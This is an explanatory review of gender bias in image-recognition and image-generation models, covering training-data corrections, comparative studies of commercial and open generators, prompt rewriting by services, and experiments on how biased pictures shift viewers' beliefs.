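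Changing the training method while keeping all the data gave a better result than balancing. The recognition model learned to do its task while preventing a second network from detecting gender in the recognition model's internal activity. For COCO, correct guesses of gender fell from 70.5% to 64.9%, nearly as much as with balancing, while the F1 score fell only to 52.5. Combining the two methods lowered correct guesses to 54.9%, but the F1 score dropped to 39.0.

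### Image generators and chat models

OpenAI's experiment with GLIDE showed that changing the training images can change a generator's bias. But a small diffusion model that Kuchlous and colleagues trained on balanced images was still biased, so developers may also have to correct the text encoder.

Retraining a large generator from scratch is often too costly, and with commercial systems outsiders can't see what the company changed, as Raza and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, is cheaper. Meta trained its generator Emu on 1.1 billion image-text pairs, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand carefully chosen, attractive pictures. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), 29% of the pictures Emu generated showed women, a more even gender mix than the Stable Diffusion models produced.

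This can't be attributed to Emu's fine-tuning, because the generators differed in many other ways and Meta chose the pictures for quality, not gender balance. But people could check a few thousand pictures for gender balance by hand. If generators learn as CLIP does, fine-tuning on a set checked this way would correct the overall share of women more easily than the link between women and nursing. This is a guess, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test generators.

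Changing CLIP's training data alone may also have little effect on bias in chat models that use CLIP to read images. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that when developers adapt different CLIP models to work with a fixed language model, the resulting systems represent images in increasingly similar ways. The bias of the original CLIP model then has little influence on the bias of the resulting system.

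### Comparing datasets of different sizes

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M with versions trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs. The researchers had each model assign one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person", to each of 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts.

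When trained on the larger dataset, the smaller models chose "criminal" less often, but the largest, ViT-L/14, chose it more often. The table shows how ViT-L/14's choices changed, in percentage points.

| People in the portraits | "Human being" | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | +63 | −65 |
| Black women | −15 | +20 | −5 |
| Latino men | +6 | +69 | −75 |
| Latina women | −41 | +36 | +5 |
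| White men | −2 | +54 | −52 |
| White women | −56 | +21 | +34 |
| Asian men | +50 | +29 | −79 |
| Asian women | +11 | +7 | −18 |

With the larger dataset, the model applied the two hostile labels, taken together, more often to most groups of women and about as often as before to most groups of men. The paper emphasises the increase in "criminal" for Black and Latino men, but for men the model mostly switched from one hostile label to the other. For three of the four groups of women, it switched from "human being" to a hostile label.

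The size of the dataset may not be the cause. LAION's builders required a CLIP score of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M but only 0.28 for the larger dataset, so the added pairs include worse matches between image and text. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that batch size, length of training and how the models split text into pieces could have affected the results, and that different labels could reverse them.

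Judging by the model file names, ViT-L/14 processed about 13 billion examples, counting repeats, when trained on the smaller dataset and 32 billion when trained on the larger one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training on unbalanced data strengthens associations between gender and occupation, so the longer training could explain some of the change.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also compared LAION with OpenAI's private data. They tested how often models matched faces with crime-related words, and measured the gap between the rates for women and men relative to the lower rate. For the larger model trained on 400 million pairs, the relative gap was 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION.

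The difference between the models is smaller in absolute terms than it looks, because the LAION model chose crime words for only 3% of the faces, compared with 13% for OpenAI's model. With equal numbers of women and men, the rates would be about 1.4% and 4.6% for the LAION model, and 11.7% and 14.3% for OpenAI's, a gap of about 3 percentage points in each.

When LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, the relative gap between women and men for crime words grew in three of four comparisons, but the gap for words about warmth shrank in three of four. Al Sahili and colleagues report these figures but write that every measure of bias got worse. Outsiders can't tell which differences between OpenAI's collection and LAION matter for bias.

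Studies of many more models have found that training data matter, but their results on filtering conflict. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models for how strongly they linked groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted bias better than the model's design or size. Datasets filtered by neural networks to improve accuracy tended to produce more bias. People usually link women with pleasant things more strongly than they link men with them, but the more accurate models tended to favour men.

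*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 models and reports better results from filtered datasets. In one test, the models had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. The study scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst, usually blond men. Models trained on larger or more carefully selected datasets tended to score higher. The paper's headline gain of 25 percentage points, however, comes from a test with cars, not people.

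These findings can both be true, because a filter that removes inaccurate captions may help a model both recognise a blond man and learn what people tend to say about men and women. Larger datasets may have a similar effect. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, a study of 43 CLIP models, found that only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced people's impressions of who looks trustworthy. None of these large comparisons tested occupations, so they don't show whether a larger or better-filtered dataset would weaken the link between nursing and women.

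### Adding women to Wikipedia

Volunteers also try to correct the skew in the source material. Women in Red, a group of Wikipedia editors, writes biographies of women, and the VisibleWikiWomen campaign collects photographs of women that anyone may reuse. These projects can change what Wikipedia's readers see, but they will probably have little effect on a model trained on the whole web.

Suppose Wikimedia supplies 1% of a dataset's pictures of engineers, and women's share of those pictures rises from 20% to 50%. If nothing else changes, women's share of all the engineers rises by

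0.01 × (50 − 20) = 0.3 percentage points

If women were 20% of the engineers on other websites too, their overall share would rise from 20% to 20.3%. Even if a generator reproduced this change exactly, researchers would need well over 100,000 pictures from each version of the model to distinguish the change from chance.

This example assumes that editors replace pictures of men. If they only add pictures of women, they need 60 new ones for every 100 existing pictures to reach 50%. Wikimedia then supplies more of the total, but women's overall share still rises by only about 0.5 points.

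The effect could be larger in several situations:

- A developer who trusts Wikimedia's pictures might count each one ten times. They would then make up about 9% of the training examples, and the increase in the first example would be 2.8 points.
- Other websites might copy the new pictures. If nine other copies of every Wikimedia picture reached the dataset, the increase would again be 2.8 points, unless the developer removed duplicates.
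- Wikimedia might supply half of the pictures of a rare occupation, in which case the increase would be 15 points.
- A model trained only on WIT could receive the full 30 points.

Editors could also make a new picture more useful by naming the occupation in its alt text. "Engineer inspecting a turbine" would probably work better than "female engineer", because it is closer to the prompt "an engineer".

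### Equal numbers or the actual workforce?

Anyone who corrects a dataset has to choose a target. The algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues lets users set any overall share of women, but it applies that share to every occupation. A developer who wants the pictures to match the workforce would need a separate target for each job.

The best argument for equal numbers of men and women is that a job title does not indicate a particular person's gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues appeal to the "principle of indifference", which holds that a model without relevant evidence should not favour either gender. If a user asks for one picture of a surgeon, a model that matches the workforce's gender split will usually draw the majority gender, so users will rarely see anyone else. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of how image generators depict hospital workers, calls for "balanced defaults" to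 avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

The best argument for matching the workforce's gender ratio, rather than using equal numbers of men and women, is that pictures are also evidence about the world. If half of the firefighters in a collection are women, viewers could conclude that fire departments no longer have trouble recruiting them. Matching the workforce also requires fewer changes to the data. To get equal numbers in an occupation with 98 pictures of men and 2 of women, a developer has to discard 96 pictures of men or repeat the 2 pictures of women many times.

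The right gender balance depends on what the model is for. Equal numbers make more sense for a generator that draws one imaginary worker at a time, and the workforce's actual proportions for a set of pictures meant to document an occupation. Because many products use the same training data, a developer can more easily adapt the balance to each product by changing the prompts or the output, although this leaves the gender associations inside the model.

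Current generators often match neither an equal gender split nor the actual workforce. Women are 48% of scientists in the US workforce, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that 82% to 99% of the scientists drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion were men. *Beyond the Prompt* tested six generators, and all of them drew only female nurses. The dispute over which standard to use mainly affects how far to correct the images for jobs that really are dominated by one gender.

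### Objections to labelling people's gender

Both targets require labeling the people in the pictures, usually with software and without their consent. Girrbach and colleagues accept that assigning identities to people can be ethically fraught. They release their labels for LAION-400M only on request, to researchers who acknowledge the ethical concerns. Restricting access lowers the risk of misuse, such as finding pictures of a particular group, but makes the audit harder to check.

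Labelling errors can also spoil the correction. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) applied two common classifiers to the same dataset. One estimated that 57% to 61% of the people were men, and the other estimated more than 70%.

Suppose 60% of the people in a set of pictures are men, but a classifier labels 70% as male because it mistakes a quarter of the women for men. A developer who discards pictures labelled "male" until the two labels are equally common will end up with about 57% women. If the classifier mistakes women for men mainly when they wear helmets or overalls, the developer will discard some of the pictures that could weaken gender stereotypes.

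Balancing women and men also does not help non-binary people. Photographs of people who have stated their own gender avoid some of these problems, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest using them in future tests. These collections are far too small to replace web data for training, but researchers can use them to check whether a correction based on software labels has worked.

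## What current models show when asked for a worker

To test image generators for gender bias, researchers write prompts that name an occupation but no gender, such as "a photo of a mechanic," and generate many pictures. The worker shown usually looks clearly like a man or a woman, and people or software label each worker's perceived gender. The researchers then compare women's share with a baseline.

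*The Digital Mirror* describes an early test of over 15,000 DALL-E 2 pictures, in which Sun and colleagues found too few women in mostly male fields and too many in mostly female ones. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that Luccioni and colleagues found that men dominated the pictures Stable Diffusion and other early generators made for 150 occupations.

### Thirteen commercial generators

For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Juan Manuel Contreras gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 prompts in July 2025. A third of the prompts described stereotypically male jobs, a third stereotypically female jobs, and a third jobs with no strong stereotype. Each generator made one picture per prompt, apart from ten refusals, which left 965 pictures. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and judged whether each picture showed a man. A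 human rater checked a sample of 140 judgements and agreed with 96% of them.

The table shows men's share of the pictures for five of the generators, along with the averages.

| | Male-stereotyped jobs | Jobs with no strong stereotype | Female-stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% |
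| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 38% |
| All 13 generators | 93% | 68% | 23% |
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% |

On average, the generators showed a higher share of men than the workforce has in all three groups of jobs. Contreras writes that they showed a lower share in the female-stereotyped jobs, but the paper's averages for those jobs are 22.5% men in the pictures and 17.0% in the workforce, a difference that is not statistically significant. The generators therefore exaggerated the stereotype of male jobs but, on average, not that of female jobs.

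Men were 47% of the people in Gen-4's images, so its overall skew was almost zero, but its association bias was the largest of any generator.

Nova Canvas's pictures followed the stereotypes least, and Contreras found no significant difference between its male and female jobs. But the figure for each group of jobs comes from about 25 pictures. The gap between the two figures is 26.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to more than 50 points.

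### Six open models in a hospital

*Beyond the Prompt* covers fewer jobs in more depth. Vandewiele and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download and run. They asked each for a portrait of a surgeon, cardiologist, hospital director, paramedic or nurse, and varied the request by putting "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate", "neutral" or no word before "portrait". They generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, job and wording, 15,000 in total, and labelled them all by eye. The table gives the average share of men.

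| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100% | 96% | 43% | 93% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 93% | 82% | 63% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92% | 92% | 85% | 67% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23% | 73% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

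FLUX.1-dev is the clearest case of a model that overrepresents women compared with the workforce. It drew women as 77% of surgeons, while women are 17% of surgeons in the UK, according to a figure the paper cites. It still drew every nurse as a woman, so its bias was not simply the reverse of the other models'.

The word before "portrait" in the prompt sometimes affected the gender split as much as the choice of model did. In FLUX.1-dev, men were 67% of the surgeons in "corporate" portraits and 5% in "beautiful" ones. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, men's share of the paramedics ranged from 94% for "corporate" to 21% for "beautiful". These words had little effect on the gender split in Qwen-Image, except that men fell to 67% of the paramedics in "beautiful" portraits.

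These shifts are far larger than chance would produce with 100 pictures each. A figure such as "67% of paramedics" is an average over five wordings that the researchers chose. A study that used only corporate portraits would have made the model look much more biased towards men.

### Why results for the same model conflict

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, has produced some of the most contradictory results. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested it alongside four other generators in *BAFIS*, using English and German prompts to produce 21,140 pictures in all. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked it for pictures of people without naming a job in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*.

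| Study | Example of a prompt | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Mirror* | "An image of a speech therapist" | 13% |
| Klassert and colleagues | "A photo of the face of an accountant" | about half |
| Weinmann and colleagues | "color portrait photograph of a person" | 48% |
| Raza and colleagues | "A CEO in an office" | 64% |

The choice of jobs can't explain the 13%, because *The Digital Mirror* covered female-dominated jobs as fully as male-dominated ones. The wording of the prompts could explain some of the difference, since asking for a face differs from asking for a worker. The service probably matters too. The Finnish team used ChatGPT in spring 2024, and Weinmann and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing a year later, so they may have tested different systems with the same name.

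Stable Diffusion XL is a better test of the methods because researchers can run the same version on their own computers. Vandewiele and colleagues found no male nurses in 500 pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, by Gupta and Brown, reports 40 men among 100 nurses from the same model. Gupta and Brown used different prompts and made smaller pictures, which could account for part of the difference. They also labeled gender with a program called DeepFace, which may have mistaken many women for men.

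Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace on 50 random pictures, which one of them labelled by eye. The software agreed with those labels on 48, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. Errors at that rate couldn't overturn their main result, that 76% of the people in 8,000 pictures were men. They could, however, badly distort the figures for a job like nursing, where almost everyone pictured may be a woman and nearly every error would count a woman as a man.

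Gupta and Brown report that men were 58% of the people pictured in ten jobs that women mostly do, while Contreras found 23% in a similar group. The first figure would mean that generators reverse the stereotypes of female jobs, and the second that they mostly reproduce them. The studies tested different models, but both included GPT Image 1. It drew men in 16% of Contreras's female-stereotyped jobs, while in Gupta and Brown's study DeepFace labelled 35% of its nurses as men. The nurse figure rests on only 20 pictures, so chance could explain much of the gap, but mislabelling women as men would also raise that figure.

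### Sample size and baseline

When about half the pictures show women, the 95% margin of error for that share is about 31 percentage points with 10 pictures, 22 with 20 and 10 with 100. Raza and colleagues had 10 pictures for each job and prompt, enough to detect a change from no women to all women but not one from 40% to 60%.

Small samples can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Gupta and Brown gave each model five wordings for every job and generated 20 pictures with each. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of men's share across the five wordings. The average was 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But if the true share of men were 80% whatever the wording, separate random samples of 20 pictures would differ by about 9 points anyway:

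√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

Using the same random starting points for every prompt may have reduced this noise. Even so, much of the measured sensitivity could be chance.

Generating more images doesn't help when the baseline is poorly defined. US labour statistics have no category for "cleaner", so Gupta and Brown used 46%, a weighted average of women's share of janitors and building cleaners (about 29%) and of maids and housekeepers (89%). Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners the models drew. That is an underrepresentation against any of these baselines, but the gap ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points.

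Klassert and colleagues compared the generators' images with German employment statistics and did not find that the generators exaggerated the workforce's gender imbalance. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five generators showed a smaller share of men than the statistics did.

However, the German study could compare only broad sectors. A sector's pictures can match the statistics even if they exaggerate the stereotype of every job in it, because too many men in some jobs can offset too many women in others. For example, equal numbers of male plumbers and female nurses have an overall skew of 0. The German result is therefore compatible with Contreras's finding that generators exaggerate the share of men in male-stereotyped jobs.

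### Prompts in other languages

An English prompt can name most jobs without implying a gender, but German, Spanish and French usually have separate job titles for men and women. In German, a male accountant is a "Buchhalter" and a female accountant is a "Buchhalterin". People also use "Buchhalter" for accountants in general.

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of 3,630 prompts to study the effect of such differences. The set covers five languages in which words for people have a gender (Arabic, German, Spanish, French and Italian), two in which only pronouns do (English and Japanese), and two with no grammatical gender (Korean and Chinese). Some prompts name a job, while others describe it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". Some German prompts use the feminine word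 or the "gender star", a spelling such as "Buchhalter*in" that is meant to include everyone.

Direct prompts with the masculine word produced the strongest bias, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025). Feminine words produced almost only images of women. Neutral descriptions and the gender star reduced the stereotypes slightly, but neutral wording also made the images match the prompt less closely.

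Grammar doesn't explain the differences between languages, however. Bias rose substantially when the researchers switched from French to Spanish, although both mark gender in job titles the same way. This is possibly because a model learns from different pictures in each language. A Spanish job title may have appeared with a more skewed set of photographs than its French equivalent, or with too few for the model to learn the job well.

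Klassert and colleagues used an extended version of the same prompts, and their results look more favourable for German. Switching from English to German prompts raised women's share from 14% to 30% in construction and maintenance and lowered it from 72% to 59% in healthcare and social services, bringing both closer to an equal split.

This may not mean that the models stereotype less in German. The German prompts included feminine job titles, which specify a woman, as well as masculine ones, which tend to produce men. If the averages include both, they will move towards the middle in every kind of job. With masculine titles alone, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and another generator, Playground v2.5, produced over 80% men. A German speaker who types the usual word for a job may therefore see fewer women than the averages suggest.

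### Smiles and age

Across both generators in *The Digital Mirror*, female workers were also more likely to be smiling (73%, compared with 30% of the men). The jobs could explain part of this gap, since people may smile more in pictures of caring professions, but even in jobs that women mostly do, Ideogram drew 82% of the women smiling and 50% of the men. Signs of ageing, such as grey hair or wrinkles, appeared in 30% of the men and 16% of the women, which fits the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found in online pictures.

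To remove the influence of the job, Weinmann and colleagues used DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL to make 768 pictures of "a man" or "a woman". On average, men's faces filled 13% of the picture and women's 10%, and women tilted their heads further to the side. The differences varied between generators. For example, DALL·E 3 drew every person smiling, while Midjourney drew almost nobody that way.

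### People who are not at work

The same team made another 576 pictures with prompts for "a person", "a warm person" and "a competent person". They collected the pictures twice, about four weeks apart, in spring 2025 to reduce the effect of any brief change to one of the services. Women were 73% of the people shown for "a person", 71% for "a warm person" and 23% for "a competent person". Stable Diffusion XL changed the most, from 88% women for "a person" to none for "a competent person".

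In Gupta and Brown's test, the same model drew men 81% of the time across 20 occupations. It therefore does not default to one gender whenever a prompt leaves gender out.

Newer commercial models also differ in how they depict a person. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in late January 2026. Each model made 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts.

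| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 1% | 87% |
| "an individual" | 8% | 90% |
| "a person" | 36% | 99% |
| "someone" | 73% | 100% |

DeepFace also produced these labels. If it tends to mistake women for men, the OpenAI model's true share of women is higher than the table shows, but Google's figures are already too high to rise much. The effect of "someone" is harder to explain as a labelling error, because the same software labelled the pictures for all four prompts.

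*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* extends the comparison to everyday life. Its 3,217 prompts cover 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The researchers generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open models from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion families. They discarded pictures with no identifiable person or with both women and men, which left 2.29 million (about 71%).

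Women were about 88% of the people shown caring for babies, 85% of those doing crafts and 83% of those shopping, but 3% of those mowing lawns, 8% of those maintaining cars and 9% of those playing computer games. Among household chores, women were 68% of the people doing laundry and 66% of those washing up, while men did most of the outdoor work. In prompts about making money, such as worrying about it, women were about 24% of the people.

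Occupation prompts produced the most extreme results of the four groups. Most of them gave almost only men, whereas prompts that paired a person with an object typically gave about 40% women. A test limited to occupations therefore overstates how strongly these models separate women and men in general. Larger models were not noticeably less biased.

It is harder to tell whether the models exaggerate gender differences in household activities. The researchers could compare occupations with labour statistics, but they had no equivalent for most activities, and their main comparison for chores was a study from 1989. Women may have done 68% of the laundry in some countries and decades but not in others, so the images are better evidence of what the models associate with women than of how far the models depart from real households.

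### Changing the output without changing the data

A company can change the gender mix of the pictures its model generates without collecting new training images. The easiest method is to rewrite prompts. If a user asks for "a firefighter", the service can send the generator "a female firefighter" without showing the user the change.

OpenAI introduced a measure of this kind for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. The company said the measure worked at the system level and applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. Users soon asked for pictures of a person holding a sign and found words such as "female" or "black" on some of the signs, which suggested that the service was adding those words to the ends of prompts. The change was separate from the reweighting of training images that OpenAI had described a month earlier.

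Raza and colleagues show how much adding words to a prompt can change the pictures. They gave the same generators plain prompts and versions that asked for diversity. The table shows women's share of the ten pictures in each condition.

| Generator and job | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, chief executive | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% | 100% |
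| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% |
| DALL·E 3, chief executive | 70% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev, chief executive | 56% | 33% |

Asking for diversity often replaced one extreme with another. The request doesn't specify how many pictures should show women, and the generator usually makes each picture independently. If "diverse chief executive" makes a woman the most likely result, a model whose output varies little will draw a woman every time. A service can avoid this by randomly adding "woman" or "man" to each prompt.

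Such a measure failed in another way in Google's Gemini. In February 2024 users posted pictures by the chatbot that showed German soldiers of the Second World War and America's founders as people of various races. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people within days. Most of the criticism was about race, but the same problem arises with gender when a prompt refers to a group whose members were all men. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where this was plainly wrong. It did not say how much of that tuning consisted of rewritten prompts. Gemini began to draw people again for some subscribers that August.

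Developers can also alter the model itself after its main training, through fine-tuning or preference training. In preference training, people compare pictures made for the same prompt, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they choose. In a common form of the method, the ideal result for two kinds of picture is

new odds of a man = old odds × (odds that raters prefer the man)^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model already draws 90% men for a job, which is odds of 9 to 1, and raters prefer pictures of men by 2 to 1, about the preference that Kay and colleagues found for heavily male jobs. With β at 1, the new odds are 18 to 1, or 95% men. With β at 0.5, they are 36 to 1, or 97%.

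Preference training could therefore strengthen a stereotype even if nobody mentions gender. It could also produce more pictures of women for prompts such as "a portrait of a person", if raters find those pictures more attractive. Weinmann and colleagues suggest instead that the surplus of women in their pictures arose because companies had deliberately corrected for bias and gone too far. Nobody can check either explanation without knowing what the companies did.

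### Why commercial output is weak evidence about training data

Suppose a service adds "woman" to a share a of its prompts and "man" to a share b, leaves the rest alone, and has a generator that always follows these words. If the generator would draw a share g of women from the original prompt, users will see

women's share = a + (1 − a − b) × g

Some services may rewrite 40% of prompts to ask for a woman and another 40% to ask for a man. If the generator draws 5% of engineers as women when the prompt doesn't specify gender, users of such a service will see 41%. If it draws 98% of nurses as women, they will see about 60%. An outsider who sees 41% female engineers can't tell whether the service rewrites prompts or its generator learned to draw women that often.

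Nova Canvas's results are close to what a service would produce by assigning gender at random in some prompts. If its generator behaved like the average of the 13, with 93% men in male-stereotyped jobs and 22.5% in female-stereotyped ones, and the service assigned a gender at random to 62% of prompts, men would be about 66% of the people in the first group and 40% in the second. Contreras observed 64% and 38%. More balanced training data could produce the same figures. Contreras thinks rewritten prompts or filtered outputs are the most likely explanation, but had no access to Amazon's system.

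The uncertainty applies to biased results too. If GPT Image 1.5 draws almost no women for "a human being", the cause could be its training pictures, later preference training or an instruction in the service. Tests of commercial models still measure what users see on a given date. A company can't excuse a biased result by blaming preference training or an instruction that it added itself.

Vandewiele and colleagues left out commercial generators because companies can hide and change such instructions. Running an open model locally removes that problem, but the developer may still have fine-tuned the model before releasing it. Outsiders can also rarely inspect an open model's training pictures, although they can for early versions of Stable Diffusion.

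## How biased images affect viewers and later training data

Biased pictures of a job may change viewers' minds about who does it, and developers may train new models on pictures that older models generated. Several experiments show that pictures can shift people's beliefs, at least briefly. It is harder to establish that generated pictures make later models more biased.

### Searching for pictures of a job

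In March 2022, 423 people from a representative US sample completed Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment on viewers' beliefs. In two groups, each person searched Google for 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54 that included "astronaut", "dietician" and "poet". One group uploaded an image for each occupation, and the other uploaded a written description from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants used a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to show which gender they most associated with an occupation.

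On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 farther from zero, in either direction, than those of the text group or the control group. If the slider measured the percentage of men in an occupation, that would be a shift of 3 percentage points, for example from 70% to 73%. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

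The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that searching for images strengthened the associations. But participants gave each rating right after an upload, so the ratings don't show how long the change lasts.

Searching for text seemed to have no effect, since the text and control groups differed by only 0.001. However, the team's statistical test could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more, nearly twice the effect of the images. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that text has no effect than that images have a stronger effect than text.

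Because the images showed gender more often than the texts, the team also compared only the uploads that revealed a gender. The average strength of the ratings was 0.41 after such an image and 0.35 after such a text. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose their own uploads, so those who chose a gendered text may have differed from those who chose a gendered image.

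### The implicit association test

After the searches, participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to look for associations that people may not report. They sorted words with two keys. In some rounds, male words shared a key with science words and female words shared one with liberal arts words, and in other rounds the pairs were swapped. The score is

D = (average time with swapped pairs − average time with stereotyped pairs) / standard deviation of the person's times

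A positive score means that the person was faster when men went with science and women with the arts.

| Groups compared | Difference in average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Images and control | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Images and text | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Text and control | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The text group's average is about halfway between those of the image and control groups, so the test doesn't show that images affect implicit bias more than text does. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Bri and Bayer describe this as a difference between the image and text groups, but the paper compares each with the control group.

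Bri and Bayer also raise wider doubts about whether the test is reliable and measures what it is supposed to, and whether experiments on priming (influencing people's responses by showing them something beforehand) can be replicated. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge the debate about reliability but defend their version of the test, citing research in which it gave stable results over decades and predicted people's judgements and behaviour. In their own two experiments, however, the implicit scores were less stable than the slider ratings, so they call the implicit results "suggestive" and rely mainly on the ratings.

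That order of priority seems right. The test also measured associations with science and the arts in general, not with the occupations people had searched for. The doubts about priming also apply to the slider ratings, but the team had already obtained similar results for those ratings in an earlier experiment with nearly the same design.

### Unfamiliar jobs

Kay and colleagues found in 2015 that changing the mix of women and men in image results can shift people's estimates of who does a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio tested this with jobs that few people know anything about. They showed 130 Americans image results for chandlers, drapers, lapidaries and perukers (wig makers). Each page of results showed either 90% men or equal numbers of women and men.

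After seeing a balanced page, participants said 58% of the time that a woman was more likely than a man to do the job, compared with 31% after a page of mostly men. When they chose between a male and a female applicant, the balanced pages made them about 24 percentage points more likely to pick the woman.

Most of this difference came from the balanced pages. Participants tended to expect a man before they saw any pictures, and the mostly male pages hardly changed that. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pages showing 90% men did make the answers about 11 points more male, while pages showing 70% women made them about 32 points more female.

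These effects are much larger than the 3-point effect in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, partly because participants had almost no evidence except the pictures. Someone who has never heard of a peruker and sees nine men and one woman can reasonably guess that most perukers are men. Participants also had to choose between "man" and "woman", so a small change in belief could reverse an answer. The results are therefore a better guide to how people form a first impression of an unfamiliar job than to how much pictures change their view of familiar ones, such as nursing or engineering.

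### Ages of workers

Guilbeault's team used a similar search task with 459 participants in its 2025 study of age. People who uploaded a picture of a woman for a job guessed an average worker age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man.

Pictures probably caused only a small part of this gap. In the control group, which saw no pictures of the jobs, people who thought a job was mostly done by women guessed 2.15 years younger than people who thought it was mostly done by men. After the team accounted for differences between occupations and between participants, the gap was 0.84 years wider in the image group.

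Walsh also reports that participants in the control group recommended hiring younger people for jobs they saw as female. Their recommendations therefore show that people already link women's jobs with youth, not that the pictures created the link.

### Generated pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect of AI-generated pictures. They asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

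Participants saw six faces at a time, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, looked at the generated pictures in sets of three for 1.5 seconds each, and then repeated the task. A control group looked at abstract fractal patterns instead. The table combines the paper's figures for the six kinds of face.

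| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Asian and Black men | 21.3% | 20.2% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| Women | 46.3% | 41.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

The increase for White men was significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment gave similar results. The effect on women is less clear. Their share fell by 4.7 points, but most of the drop came from Asian women, whose share fell from 20.2% to 17.1%. The share of White women hardly changed. The pictures overrepresented one race as well as one gender, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

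Participants made their second set of choices soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long the effect lasts. A person who scrolls past one such picture would presumably be affected less than someone who has just seen many pictures of the same job.

### How generated pictures could reach training data

The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists feedback among four mechanisms that "recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people". The institute says bias grows because "biased output becomes part of the data on which the next model trains". For this to happen with pictures of workers, people would have to publish generated pictures, dataset builders would have to collect them, and training on them would have to make the next model more biased.

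Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that Stable Diffusion's 10 million users make millions of images a day. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these reach public web pages, since users can keep images to themselves or delete them. But some spread widely. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, mention unrealistic AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks that came to dominate image search results for the real birds.

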